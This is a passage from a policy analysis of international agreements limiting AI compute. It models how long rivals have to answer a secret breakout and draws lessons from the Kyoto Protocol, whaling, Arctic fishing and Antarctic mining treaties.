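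When the rivals are exactly equal, a secret programme puts its owner ahead on the first day, and no amount of monitoring could catch it before that. The question is then how large a lead has to be before it is decisive. Gan measures this by the progress a full-speed programme would make in its first Δ months, which gives:

window = (1/γ) × ln[1 + (e^(γΔ) − 1) × e^(−γd)]

In this formula, d is the number of months since the pause began, and γ is the growth rate of research capacity, which is ln 2/12 per month in the main example. If a 12-month lead is decisive, the window for answering a secret breach shrinks from 12 months at the start of the pause to 7.02 months after one year and 3.86 months after two, and cooperation is supportable until month 12.4. If a six-month lead is decisive, cooperation is never supportable.

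### An agreement signed in a shortage

Compute in Gan's model grows from the first day, so the paper gives no results for a shortage. The calculations below are not in the paper. They extend its formula for equal rivals, using a decisive lead of 12 months.

Suppose a blockade of Taiwan keeps compute flat for the first 12 months of an agreement, after which it doubles every six months. A decisive lead still takes the same amount of research, 17.3 months of work at the starting speed (12/ln 2). A secret programme that began on the day of signing would do 12 months of that work during the flat year. It would finish the remaining 5.3 months of work in about 4.6 months, because compute would be growing again. The window at signing is therefore about 16.6 months.

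By the time supply recovers, the time to answer a secret breach has fallen to 12 months. Nobody has added to the stock of chips, but a programme that starts later spends less time in the flat period. The time to answer reaches the critical value 12.4 months after recovery, or 24.4 months after signing, and the only effect of the flat year is to delay the problem by a year.

What happens next depends on how fast compute grows after recovery:

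| Compute doubles every | Growth per year | Window at recovery, months | Months from recovery until the window is too short |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 16-fold | 9.5 | 4.3 |
| 6 months | 4-fold | 12.0 | 12.4 |
| 9 months | 2.5-fold | 13.3 | 20.4 |

Recent growth is closest to the nine-month row. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Doubling every three months would be much faster than either rate, though many new fabs opening at once might briefly produce it.

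Growth in raw computing capacity may also understate the growth that matters. In November, Epoch AI found that raw capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, while the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold. If agents do most of the research, the six-month row may be the better estimate.

Compute has kept growing during the 2026 shortage, so an agreement signed now would not get a year of flat compute, and the time to answer a secret breach would start shrinking at once. At the nine-month rate, two equal rivals who signed at the end of 2026 would reach the critical window in about September 2028, around when the first large wave of new fabs is due.

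All these dates assume that the agreement restrains research or training but lets the stock of chips grow. If it instead capped the stock at the starting level, and the parties really complied, a breakout in the fifth year would begin with no more compute than one in the first. The window would stay at 12 months, assuming that the cheat's compute doubled every six months once the breakout began. A cap at three times the starting stock, which would not bind for about a year, would let the window fall to 7.9 months and hold it there, which is still long enough. But even if everyone obeyed the cap until the breakout, a recovery in chip supply could make the window slightly too short. It would be 6.6 months if idle fabs let the cheat double its compute every three months.

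A cap on chips therefore protects the time available to answer a secret breach better than a ceiling on training runs does. But Gan holds payoffs fixed, which leaves out the rising cost of such a cap after chip supply recovers.

### How much the dates can bear

Gan chose the payoffs and writes that no evidence guides the values of survival and control. The dates depend heavily on these payoffs. If the leader expected to win 55 percent of the control in a race instead of half, the follower would gain less from the pause, and cooperation could be supported only to month 10.8.

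The AI Futures Project's own estimate of the danger implies about an 80 percent chance of catastrophe if both countries race, so the leader would rather let a cheating rival get ahead than race it. The leader's threat to restart development is therefore not credible until safety research has made a race less dangerous, and cooperation can be sustained only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If full-speed development carried a 25 percent risk instead, a pause would be worth so little that cooperation could not be sustained after month 0.1. More compute still shortens the window in every case, but month 18.9 should not be read as a forecast.

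It is also unclear whether a follower would gain a lasting advantage by overtaking a paused leader. In one simulation, the follower breaks out on the first day and gets ahead while the leader stays paused for the scheduled 36 months. The leader then restarts and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists, in month 39.6. The breakout matters only if the follower can benefit from its temporary lead before then. If all that matters is being first to build such AI, this follower has little reason to cheat.

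At the start of the pause, each country pays about 0.86 for monitoring, slightly more than the 0.8 that development would cost in a race. That looks too high if it covers only inspectors and equipment. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) treat the monitoring budget as typically negligible beside the cost of arms and war. In their model, two states can always find a deal if inspections reveal only whether a state is complying, however tempting it is to cheat. On that view, the agreement in the main example wouldn't fail because of the cost of inspections.

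Coe and Vaynman argue that the main obstacle to inspections is that inspectors learn about more than compliance. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and his personal security office. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. The inspections that would have proved Iraq's compliance would also have helped his enemies remove him.

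Growing compute would make this problem worse even if monitoring were free. The faster a country can break out of the limits, the more closely the others have to watch it, but it doesn't become any more willing to expose its secrets. Even if some level of inspection satisfies every country when the agreement begins, there may later be no level that does.

Verifying a limit on the number of chips should expose fewer secrets than verifying a limit on what each one computes. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s limited large warships without inspections, because the ships took years to build and spies could count them. Governments made no such deal on aircraft, since civilian factories could switch to making bombers and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its military stocks had fallen. A large data centre is about as hard to hide as a shipyard, but the work its chips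 are doing can't be seen from outside.

This comparison is less reliable for small or hidden sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, relies on a single analysis for the claim that monitors can detect a site with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s. That analysis doesn't establish the smallest site monitors could find, and the survey acknowledges that it says little about active concealment. The survey also doesn't cover what happens after detection. In the main example, a two-month delay in responding brings the last supportable date forward by eight months, so slow governments could lose much of the benefit of good inspections.

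Monitoring may become cheaper and less intrusive. Coe and Vaynman argue that satellites made the SALT I agreement on nuclear missiles possible, after similar talks had failed in 1964, and that a better inspection method made the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles possible. The United States had first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised that it couldn't accept them at its own sites. The negotiators settled on narrower access, and the Americans devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles.

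Something similar might work for AI. Scher and colleagues note that, with 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does. Inspectors might be able to check the connections without looking at the model, though new methods could remove the difference. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible mechanisms and ranks them by informally weighing their effectiveness against drawbacks such as lost privacy and the research they still need. The Institute for Progress, an American policy group, wants the United States to use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, which the two governments could do before agreeing on any limit.

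The price of monitoring would have to fall quickly. If the rivals were equal and compute doubled every six months, the price would have to be 44 percent lower by month 24 of the pause and 70 percent lower by month 36, and then halve about every year. If compute doubled every nine months, the price would eventually have to halve every 18 months.

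## Kyoto emissions targets that cost Russia nothing after the Soviet collapse

The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases, gave Russia and Ukraine targets they could meet without doing anything. Other parties later tried to remove the surplus allowances this created. A compute limit signed during a chip shortage would also be easy to meet at first, so that dispute is a useful but imperfect comparison.

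### A baseline from before the collapse

The Protocol set targets for 38 industrialised and formerly communist countries. Each country's allowance for 2008–2012 was:

allowance = emissions in the base year × target percentage × 5 years

The targets were percentages of emissions in a base year, usually 1990. The European Union's was 92 percent, Japan's was 94, and Russia's and Ukraine's were 100. Countries received their allowances as tradable units, each permitting one tonne of carbon dioxide or the equivalent in other gases. A country could sell the units it didn't need or keep them for the next period.

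By 1997 Soviet heavy industry had collapsed. In the formerly communist countries with targets, annual emissions had already fallen by 2.2 billion tonnes from the base year, according to Morel and Shishlov (2014), in *Ex-post Evaluation of the Kyoto Protocol*. The negotiators knew this and expected the United States to buy many of the spare units. The final accounts in UNFCCC's *Annual compilation and accounting report for Annex B Parties* (2015), from the UN climate secretariat, show how much room Russia and Ukraine had:

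| 2008–2012, billion tonnes | Allowance | Emissions | Unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 16.62 | 11.19 | 5.43 (33%) |
| Ukraine | 4.60 | 2.00 | 2.60 (57%) |

Critics called the unused units "hot air" because nobody had cut emissions to earn them. *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016) found that the participating countries together beat their targets by 2.4 billion tonnes a year, and estimated hot air at 2.2 billion tonnes a year.

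*The Kyoto Protocol Emission Allocations* (Victor, Nakicenovic and Victor, 2001) estimated in its middle scenario that the surplus would be worth between $22 billion and $170 billion over the five years. Then the United States, which would have been the largest buyer, refused to ratify the protocol. Morel and Shishlov estimate that all the eastern European sellers together earned only a few billion euros.

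Much of that money came from project credits. A foreign investor paid to cut emissions at, for example, a Ukrainian factory, and received credits that Ukraine deducted from its own emissions allowance. A country with a tight target had to check that the cut was real, or it would give away allowance it needed. Ukraine had allowance to spare, and it credited nitric acid plants on the most generous assumptions possible, while France used much stricter ones. Ukraine also kept incomplete emissions records for several years, until it lost the right to trade credits internationally for some months in 2011 and 2012.

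This weakens one argument for signing a slack compute limit early, which is that the parties could use the years before the limit binds to build a good inspection system. Ukraine had little reason to count its emissions carefully while its target was slack. The threat of losing permit sales gave it one, and a compute agreement without tradable permits would need some other penalty for bad records.

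### What Russia got for signing

The Protocol could take effect only if it covered 55 percent of the industrialised countries' 1990 emissions. After the United States pulled out, it could not reach that threshold without Russia, which accounted for 17.4 percent. Russia announced in 2002 that it would ratify but didn't do so until November 2004.

During the delay, Russian officials and economists argued mainly about whether the target would limit emissions later. Andrei Illarionov, President Putin's economic adviser, predicted that a growing economy would soon push emissions past the 1990 level. His institute claimed that staying below that level until 2012 would limit economic growth to 1.25 percent a year. Economists at Environmental Defense, an American campaign group, replied that Russia would use only 86 percent of its allowance even if its economy doubled. Russia ended up using 67 percent.

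Henry and Sundstrom (2007), in *Russia and the Kyoto Protocol*, conclude that Putin ratified mainly to help Russia's image and its other dealings with Europe. In May 2004 the European Union agreed to support Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization. Environmental Defense had carried messages between the two sides during the talks. One of its economists later told Henry and Sundstrom that the group had suggested to the European Commission that Russia might ratify if the EU stopped insisting on higher gas prices inside Russia. Putin denied any formal bargain but said that Europe's flexibility on trade would help. The evidence comes mostly from interviews and press reports, and Putin kept his reasons largely to himself, but the timing is consistent with their conclusion.

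Russia was therefore rewarded for accepting a target that cost it nothing. The United States and China would both have similar leverage in talks on compute, since an agreement without either would achieve little. Illarionov's campaign also suggests that governments may not judge a compute cap only by its cost on the day they sign. He was wrong about Russian emissions, but he still helped to delay ratification for two years. An adviser who warned that a chip cap would bind by 2028 could cite fabs already under construction as evidence.

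### Cancelling the headroom

In December 2010 Russia told the UN it would not take a target for the Kyoto Protocol's second period, 2013–2020. A year later, at the climate conference in Durban, its chief negotiator, Alexander Bedritsky, said the Protocol could not solve the problem "without the participation of key emitters", according to the environmental group Bellona (2011).

At the 2012 Doha conference, Russia insisted on carrying over its unused emissions units, which *Russia Confirms Emissions Goal at Doha Talks* (Johnson's Russia List) valued at around $38 billion. That is about $7 a tonne. The price of project credits later fell below 50 cents a tonne.

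Other countries feared that the surplus would make the new targets meaningless. *Doha Decisions on the Kyoto Surplus Explained* (Kollmuss, 2013) cites an estimated surplus of 13 billion tonnes across all parties. If countries with new targets had used all of it, they could have avoided further cuts until well after 2020. African countries, small island states and Brazil proposed strict limits on its use.

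The compromise let countries with new targets keep their old units but restricted their use and trade. Countries without a new target could no longer sell to those with one, so Russia had no market for its almost six billion units. Japan, Norway, Australia and others also promised not to buy old units.

The parties also dealt with future surpluses. Under a new paragraph, Article 3.7ter, a country had to cancel any part of its new allowance that exceeded its recent emissions:

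units cancelled = allowance for 2013–2020 − 8 × average yearly emissions in 2008–2010

If the result was negative, the country cancelled nothing. Kollmuss gives projections for the three countries outside the European Union that stood to lose most:

| Million tonnes | Yearly allowance under its own target | Average yearly emissions, 2008–2010 | Units cancelled | Surplus by 2020 without the rule | Shortfall by 2020 with it |
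|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 706 | 390 | 2,532 | 2,115 | 417 |
| Kazakhstan | 342 | 255 | 695 | 404 | 290 |
| Belarus | 122 | 89 | 265 | 171 | 94 |

All three had proposed targets that let their emissions grow by a third or more. Article 3.7ter would have tightened these targets enough to restrict their emissions, assuming their economies grew as projected.

Ukraine could have avoided most of the effect by accepting a lower target. It could use units left over from the first period only for emissions above its official target, so it could not use them with a target as high as 706 million tonnes a year. With a target of 390 million, those units would have covered emissions 65 percent above the target for all eight years, according to Morel and Shishlov's figures. Belarus and Kazakhstan had no leftover units because neither had a target in force in the first period.

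### The objections

Ukraine's footnote to its target in the amendment rejected any cancellation of "this legitimately acquired sovereign property" (UNFCCC, *Outcome of the work of the Ad Hoc Working Group*, 2012). A Belarusian negotiator said he would advise his country to leave the Protocol (Parnell, *Belarus threaten to leave Kyoto Protocol after Doha controversy*). Kazakhstan asked the UN to clarify how the rule applied.

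Russia had no new allowance to cancel, but it also objected, mostly to the procedure. In its declaration, the Russian Federation (2013) argued that the conference had a mandate to change only the list of targets, and that any other amendment needed six months' notice. Delegates had received the final text on the day they adopted it. Russia, Belarus and Ukraine had drafted an alternative, which the conference ignored. Parnell describes the conference president gavelling the deal through while Russia's negotiator tried to get his attention. Russia also complained in the declaration that the record showed no objections when there had been several.

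The three countries could also point to a double standard. The European Union applied the rule to its members' combined allowance, so western members' tight targets offset the loose targets of Poland and Romania, and the Union didn't have to cancel any units. Applied to each member separately, the rule would have cancelled 2.7 billion units, more than Ukraine stood to lose.

The amendment needed 144 countries to accept it and entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it governed, according to the UNFCCC. Countries could apply it provisionally before then, but for eight years the treaty did not oblige a country that disliked the cancellation to carry it out. By contrast, the parties to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer can tighten existing limits without waiting for each country to ratify.

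### Canada left and Japan paid

Unlike Russia, Canada had to cut its emissions to meet its target of 6 percent below the 1990 level, and it emitted more than the target allowed. On 15 December 2011 it gave a year's notice of withdrawal, which took effect 16 days before the first commitment period ended. Its environment minister, Peter Kent, said that staying would mean spending about 14 billion Canadian dollars on emissions units from other countries, and complained that the treaty didn't limit the United States or China.

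The timing also spared Canada a formal finding that it had missed its target, since expert teams were not due to judge compliance until 2016. A compute agreement that averaged each party's use over several years and checked the totals afterwards would have the same weakness, because a party could exceed its limit, give notice and withdraw before the check.

Some countries with binding targets stayed in. Shishlov and colleagues found that nine of the 36 full participants emitted more than their targets allowed, and all nine covered the difference with units or credits from elsewhere. Japan emitted 7.8 percent more than its allowance, before any credit for forests, and bought units from countries including Ukraine. It then refused a target for the second period, as did New Zealand. A country could do the same just as easily at the end of the five-year agreement that Finke proposes.

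Countries such as Japan could exceed their targets and buy units to cover the excess cheaply, because Russia and Ukraine had so many to spare. A compute cap might not offer that option. The United States could exceed a chip cap this way only if the treaty allowed trading and China had permits to sell, and Washington seems unlikely to pay China for permission to install chips. On the other hand, an agreement that bound both countries would address Kent's complaint that the largest rivals were free to do as they liked.

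### How much of this applies to chips

Russian emissions never returned to their 1990 level, so the Kyoto target never forced Russia to choose between compliance and economic growth. Victor and colleagues had predicted that Russia and Ukraine would leave once the surplus ran out and stopped earning money. That could have happened as early as 2011 in their most carbon-heavy scenario, but not until 2040 in the middle one. Russia refused a new target while it still had billions of spare units, although they were earning little by then. Its later behaviour is therefore not evidence of what a government does when recovery makes an old limit bind. Canada and Japan are better evidence, though neither started with slack from an economic collapse.

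A shared chip cap would probably bind much sooner than Russia's target would have, as the cap of 130 chips did in the second year of the worked example. New fabs would remove the slack by increasing supply, so the agreement would not need a provision like Article 3.7ter to remove it.

The exception is a cap that stays above one party's actual stock of chips, as an equal ceiling might for China. American negotiators might then try to lower China's ceiling towards its stock, and China could answer, as Ukraine did, that the unused allowance was its property. The same dispute could follow a blockade of Taiwan if the parties based their caps on their installation plans from before the blockade. Kyoto's history suggests they should settle the baseline before signing, since Ukraine had been counting on its surplus for 15 years by the time other countries tried to cancel part of it.

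Kyoto also let countries carry over unused emissions permits. Suppose a chip treaty had the same rule and capped output at 100 chips a year. If fabs made only 40 a year during a two-year shortage, the parties would have 120 permits left over. When supply recovered in the third year, they could lawfully make 220 chips instead of 100.

### Paris pledges that go further on paper

The Paris Agreement of 2015 replaced Kyoto's negotiated targets with pledges that each country writes for itself. Under Article 4.3, each new pledge is to represent a "progression" beyond the country's current one. This rule compares a pledge with the previous pledge, whereas Kyoto's Article 3.7ter compared an allowance with actual emissions. A country that starts with enough slack can therefore make several pledges, each stronger than the last, before any requires it to cut emissions.

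Russia has set successively stricter emissions targets, but its emissions in 2008–2012 were already 33 percent below the base year. Before Doha, it was preparing a 2020 target of 15 to 25 percent below 1990, according to *Russia Likely to Soften Emissions Targets* (Oliphant 2012). Its 2020 pledge under the Paris Agreement was to keep 2030 emissions at least 30 percent below 1990, and its 2025 pledge was to cut emissions by 33 to 35 percent by 2035.

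The Paris pledges are looser than they look because they subtract the carbon that Russia's forests absorb, which the 33 percent figure leaves out. Russia classes nearly two-thirds of its forests as managed and takes credit for the carbon they absorb. Climate Home News' *Russia justifies fossil gas use by citing contentious COP28 loophole* (2025) reports that Climate Action Tracker, a research project that grades national pledges, called that share "inflated". Russia could meet the 2035 pledge with little or no new effort unless its emissions grew or its forests absorbed much less.

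Other countries have few ways to demand more. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice advised that neglecting climate commitments is unlawful and that states that do so may owe reparations. The UN General Assembly backed that opinion in May 2026 with a non-binding resolution, passed by 141 votes to 8. Russia and the United States voted against it (The Moscow Times, 2026).

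## Limits that continue by default in whaling, Arctic fishing and Antarctic mining

Japan and New Zealand escaped Kyoto's limits by declining new targets when the first period ended. Each period needed a fresh agreement, so a government that disliked its limit only had to wait for it to expire. In some other treaties, a limit stays in force until enough governments act to end it. These treaties differ from Kyoto in their continuation rule, which sets what happens if the parties agree on nothing.

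Limits on whaling, Arctic fishing and Antarctic mining all continue by default. Governments limited whaling when many whale stocks were low, Arctic fishing when melting ice had only begun to open the central Arctic Ocean to fishing boats, and Antarctic mining when nobody was mining there. Only the whaling ban has lasted through a recovery, because some whale stocks have grown back.

### A whaling ban with a promised review

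Whalers killed about 2.9 million whales in the twentieth century, including nearly 70,000 a year in the 1960s, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–14 September 2018* (2018). Governments had set up the International Whaling Commission (IWC) under a 1946 convention to conserve whales so that the industry could keep hunting them. They expected depleted species to have "an interval for recovery", after which larger stocks would allow larger catches, according to the preamble in the Centre for International Law's *1946 International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (1946).

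In 1972 a United Nations conference called for a ten-year halt to commercial whaling. The International Whaling Commission (IWC), which then had 14 members, preferred to regulate each stock separately, according to the 1992 editorial *Whither Whaling?* In 1982, 37 members attended the annual meeting, and 25 of them voted to set commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985/86 season. Seven voted against and five abstained. Changing the IWC's catch rules, which are in a document called the Schedule, takes three-quarters of the votes cast, so the ban passed with one vote more than the 24 it needed.

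The International Whaling Commission's *The 'moratorium'* gives several reasons for the decision, including that scientists knew too little about many stocks for members to agree on catch limits, and that members disagreed about whether whaling was acceptable at all. Better data could settle the dispute over catch limits, but it would not persuade a government that objected to killing whales.

The ban is paragraph 10(e) of the International Whaling Commission's *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling, 1946 Schedule* (2018). It sets the limits at zero for the first season "and thereafter". The members agreed to keep the ban under review and, "by 1990 at the latest", to assess its effects and consider other limits. They did not specify what would happen if a review ended in disagreement, so in that case the limits stay at zero.

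The zero limit overrides an older formula under which catches would have risen as whales recovered. The formula compares each stock with the level that gives its maximum sustainable yield (MSY), the largest catch it can supply every year without shrinking. Whalers may not hunt a stock that is more than 10 percent below that level. For a stock between 0 and 10 percent below it:

largest permitted catch = 0.9 × MSY × (1 − s/10)

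Here s is the shortfall in percent. Whalers could take 54 percent of MSY each year from a stock 4 percent below the level, and 90 percent from a stock with no shortfall. The formula is still in the Schedule and would allow whalers to hunt fin whales between East Greenland and Iceland, but paragraph 10(e) keeps the limit there at zero.

The International Whaling Commission promised a "comprehensive assessment" for 1990 without defining the term. Its Scientific Committee eventually took it to mean an in-depth study of every whale stock, and years later the Commission was still working through the stocks. In 1992 the Committee suggested that minke whales in the Antarctic and the North Atlantic could sustain some hunting, according to EBSCO's *Norway Resumes Whaling in Defiance of International Ban*. The Commission kept the catch limit at zero.

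In 1994 the members accepted a new formula, the Revised Management Procedure, for setting catches if the ban ended. But a resolution that year (International Whaling Commission, 1994) barred use of the formula until the Schedule also contained a complete management scheme, including inspections. Adding the scheme would take another three-quarters vote. The members negotiated over it until 2007, when they recognised they were at an impasse. Governments that opposed all whaling had little reason to settle, because the ban would stay in place without an agreement.

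Talks on a broader deal collapsed in 2010. Japan said it had already agreed to cut its Antarctic catch quota from 935 whales to 200 by 2020, and that a main obstacle was the demand that it set a date for stopping altogether. Its opponents could ask for more because the ban would remain in place if the talks failed.

### Whales that recovered

The International Whaling Commission publishes the stock estimates that its scientists have agreed on. These are some of them:

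| Stock | Earlier estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Fin whales, East Greenland to the Faroes | 14,800 (1987–89) | 40,800 (2015) |
| Humpbacks, part of the Antarctic feeding grounds | 10,230 (1985–91) | 42,000 (1991–2004) |
| Minke whales, north-east Atlantic | 65,000 (1989) | 104,700 (2014–19) |
| Blue whales, Southern Hemisphere | 560 (1985–91) | 2,300 (1991–2004) |
| Antarctic minke whales | 720,000 (1985–91) | 515,000 (1991–2004) |

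The margins of error are wide. For fin whales and humpbacks, the later range of plausible figures lies entirely above the earlier one, so those stocks very probably grew. The ranges for the other stocks overlap. Scientists have not settled whether the fall in Antarctic minke whale numbers is real or a result of the survey methods.

On its population status page, the International Whaling Commission calls the North Atlantic's minke whales healthy and estimates that there are around 200,000. *Common Minke Whale*, from NAMMCO, a body of North Atlantic countries that manages hunting, puts the number at over 220,000. Governments for and against whaling can therefore roughly agree on the number of minke whales and still disagree about the ban. The same zero limit also covers stocks that remain far below their old size. The Antarctic may have had 200,000 to 300,000 blue whales before whaling, about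 a hundred times the latest estimate.

Minke whales are also a poor match for chips in a shortage. They were plentiful when the ban began, since whalers had started to hunt them heavily in the Antarctic only in the early 1970s, so the ban constrained companies that hunted them from the first season. Fin whales are a closer match, because there were fewer of them to catch when the ban began and it now rules out a larger catch than it did then.

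The growing burden of the ban fell on very few governments. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin counted only Norway, Iceland and Japan as whaling nations in 2018, out of the whaling commission's 89 members. Several other members have indigenous communities that hunt whales for food, but the ban doesn't cover those hunts. Most governments with a vote on the ban gave up nothing by keeping it. In a compute agreement, the United States and China would both bear the burden of the limit, and each would have a decisive say in whether it continued.

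### How Norway, Iceland and Japan kept whaling

A government can exempt itself from a change to the Schedule by objecting within 90 days. If one does, the others get more time to object. Norway, Japan, Peru and the Soviet Union objected to the ban. Peru withdrew its objection in 1983, but Norway and Russia never withdrew theirs, so the zero limit doesn't apply to them. Norway hunts commercially under its objection. Russia could do the same but isn't one of the three whaling nations, which suggests that the ban isn't the only thing limiting catches.

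Iceland missed its chance to object and left the IWC on 30 June 1992. EBSCO describes this as a response to the Commission's refusal to allow minke hunting that year. But a member leaving in June has to give notice by 1 January, so Iceland must have decided to leave before that refusal.

Iceland rejoined in October 2002 with a reservation, which stated that it accepted the convention except for paragraph 10(e). It promised not to hunt commercially before 2006, or after that while talks on the management scheme were making progress. According to the International Whaling Commission's *2002 Special Meeting* (2002), members voted 19 to 18 to readmit Iceland. Eighteen governments objected to the reservation. Iceland resumed whaling in 2006, the year when delegates first recognised that the talks had stalled. Leaving and rejoining gave it nearly the same exemption that Norway got by objecting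 on time.

Japan objected to the whaling ban before the deadline and killed 5,519 whales in the 1985/86 season, but it withdrew its objection in stages between May 1987 and April 1988. Statista attributes the withdrawal to a US threat to shut Japanese boats out of American fishing grounds, which was pressure from outside the whaling convention.

Japan then relied on Article VIII of the convention, which lets each government issue its citizens permits to kill whales for research and decide how many they may take. Japanese whalers killed 17,637 whales under these permits between 1987 and 2019. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that the scientific aims of Japan's Antarctic programme did not justify the numbers it took. Japan started a new Antarctic programme the next year.

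The three countries killed more than 44,000 whales between 1986 and August 2024, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency (2024), a campaign group. That is about 1,150 a year, or roughly a fifth of what Japan alone killed in 1985/86. Catches stayed low even though the governments that most wanted to hunt had found ways around the ban. The ban, American pressure and limited demand for whale meat probably all contributed, but these figures don't measure how much each did.

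### Votes to end the ban

In 2006 the members adopted, by 33 votes to 32, a declaration that the ban was no longer necessary. It had no effect on catches, because changing the Schedule would have taken 49 of those 65 votes. If a simple majority had been enough, the ban could well have ended that year, though some governments might have voted differently if the ban itself had been at stake.

Japan made its last big attempt in September 2018, at the IWC's meeting in Brazil. It proposed a committee on sustainable whaling and catch limits for stocks that the scientists considered healthy. The package would also have allowed a simple majority, rather than three-quarters, to change the Schedule, the Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported. Its *Highlights and images for 14 September 2018* (2018) explains that Japan tied the parts together so that none would take effect unless the change to the Schedule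 passed.

The International Whaling Commission (IWC) rejected the package by 41 votes to 27, with 2 abstentions. Japan needed 51 of the 68 votes cast, so 18 votes against were enough to block the change. The package would also have failed under the voting rule Japan had proposed. Japan left the IWC in 2019, after arguing for the change for more than thirty years.

The whaling ban was still in force in autumn 2026, forty years after it took effect. At a meeting in Hobart, Antigua and Barbuda proposed a resolution that would have opened a path back to commercial whaling, with Palau, St. Kitts and Nevis, St. Lucia and Togo as co-sponsors. Alberts (2026) reported in *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* that Grenada, another Caribbean member, withdrew the resolution on the last day.

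The three-quarters rule also stops opponents of whaling from adding further limits. A proposal for a South Atlantic whale sanctuary failed at the same meeting, as it had at several earlier ones. Because the rule makes the Schedule hard to change, the narrow vote of 1982 has mattered more than any vote since.

Quotas for indigenous hunts used to lapse by default after a fixed number of years, and a new quota needed a three-quarters vote. In 2002 the Scientific Committee agreed that bowhead whales could sustain the hunts in Alaska and the Russian region of Chukotka, but the proposal to continue them failed at the regular meeting and came back to a special meeting later that year. In 2018 the members changed the rule so that, from 2026, a quota carries over every six years without a new vote if the scientists advise that it won't harm the stock, the country concerned doesn't ask for a change,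 and the Commission finds that the hunt is continuing as before.

### Arctic fishing before the ice retreats

The agreement on fishing in the central Arctic Ocean began as an almost purely slack limit. It covers the high seas around the North Pole, beyond the fishing zones of the five coastal states. In the preamble to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Agreement to prevent unregulated high seas fisheries in the central Arctic Ocean*, the parties say that ice had made fishing there impossible until recently and that commercial fishing was unlikely to become viable soon.

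Nine countries and the European Union finished two years of negotiations in November 2017, according to IISD (2017). The countries were Canada, China, Denmark, Iceland, Japan, Norway, Russia, South Korea and the United States. They included likely fishing powers as well as the countries around the ocean. The agreement could take effect only after all ten parties had ratified it. According to the Government of Canada's *Agreement to Prevent Unregulated High Seas Fisheries in the Central Arctic Ocean* (2018), the parties signed it on 3 October 2018 and it took effect on 25 June 2021.

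The parties left open the possibility of fishing in the future. A government may license its boats to fish commercially once a regional fisheries organisation has adopted rules for managing the stocks, or once the parties have agreed on interim rules. It may also license small exploratory catches under common rules, after notifying the other parties and giving them a chance to comment.

A joint research programme is meant to inform these decisions. Scientists are to find out whether the area has, or will have, fish stocks that boats could harvest sustainably, and how fishing would affect the rest of the ecosystem. The parties must share data and hold joint scientific meetings at least every two years, and at least two months before the governments meet. The governments then decide whether to start negotiating a permanent fisheries body.

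Starting the research early helps because no party yet has a fleet in the area whose income depends on the findings. Griffith (2021), in *The International Agreement to Prevent Unregulated Fishing in the High Seas*, describes the first 16 years as time to study an ecosystem that is emerging as the ice retreats. But research may not settle whether to lift a limit. In whaling, IWC members could accept the estimates of minke whale numbers from the commission's own scientists and still refuse to allow a catch.

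The first term lasts 16 years, until June 2037. The agreement then continues automatically for five years at a time unless a party objects, either at the last meeting before a term ends or in writing at least six months before it ends. A single objection ends the agreement for all ten parties.

Substantive decisions need consensus, so any party can also stop the group from adopting its own fishing rules. Suppose fish stocks move north by 2036, and one country wants to catch them while another wants to keep the area closed. The second country could block interim rules, and the first could respond by ending the whole agreement the next year. Both would then face unregulated fishing, unless an existing fisheries body covered the area. Both therefore have a reason to agree on rules beforehand, though the country that would mind unregulated fishing less has the stronger bargaining position.

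The 16-year term prevents any one party from ending the agreement before 2037 by objecting to its renewal, but a party can withdraw at any time on six months' notice. The other parties would stay under the limit, so a government that wanted the fish for itself would gain more from withdrawing than from objecting, at least until the others withdrew too.

### Antarctic mining after 2048

Ending the ban on Antarctic mining would take far more agreement. Governments first planned to regulate mining there and adopted a convention to do so in 1988. According to the Australian Antarctic Program, Australia announced in May 1989 that it would not sign, and France joined it that August in calling for stronger protection. In 1991 the parties adopted the Madrid Protocol, which forbids all mineral-related activity except scientific research.

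The consultative parties, the countries that jointly govern Antarctica under a 1959 treaty, hold most of the power to change the Protocol. Until 2048, all of them must agree to any modification, according to the explanatory note to Britain's *Antarctic Act 2013* (2013). The Protocol took effect on 14 January 1998, and once fifty years have passed, any consultative party can call a conference to review how it works.

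Many people have taken this to mean that the ban expires in 2048, which the Australian Antarctic Program calls a common misconception. If nobody calls a conference, or if a conference ends in disagreement, the ban continues. To lift it through a conference, governments would have to go through these steps, which are in Article 25 of the University of Oregon's *The Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty*:

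1. They would draft a binding legal regime for mining, with an agreed way to decide whether any mining is acceptable and on what conditions.
2. A majority of all parties would adopt the change, including three-quarters of the countries that were consultative parties in 1991.
3. Three-quarters of the current consultative parties would ratify it, including every country that was a consultative party in 1991.

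In the last step, any one of the countries that were consultative parties in 1991 can keep the ban in force by not ratifying. Governments that want to mine also have to agree on rules for mining before they can lift the ban, and the effort to allow whaling stalled at the stage of agreeing on rules.

Article 25 also lets any party leave the Protocol if a conference adopts a change to the mining ban and the change hasn't taken effect within three years. The withdrawal takes effect two years after the party gives notice. If a conference adopted a change in 2048, the first country could leave in 2053. This weakens the veto, because a country that refuses to ratify can keep the ban in the Protocol but can't stop others from leaving and mining outside it.

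No government can use this exit until a large majority has voted for a mining regime, and the Protocol has no other withdrawal clause. It also forbids reservations, which rules out the method Iceland used to rejoin the IWC. A country that never joined could still mine, but in 2016 the 38 parties included every nation active in Antarctica, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection*.

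### Who has to act to end each limit

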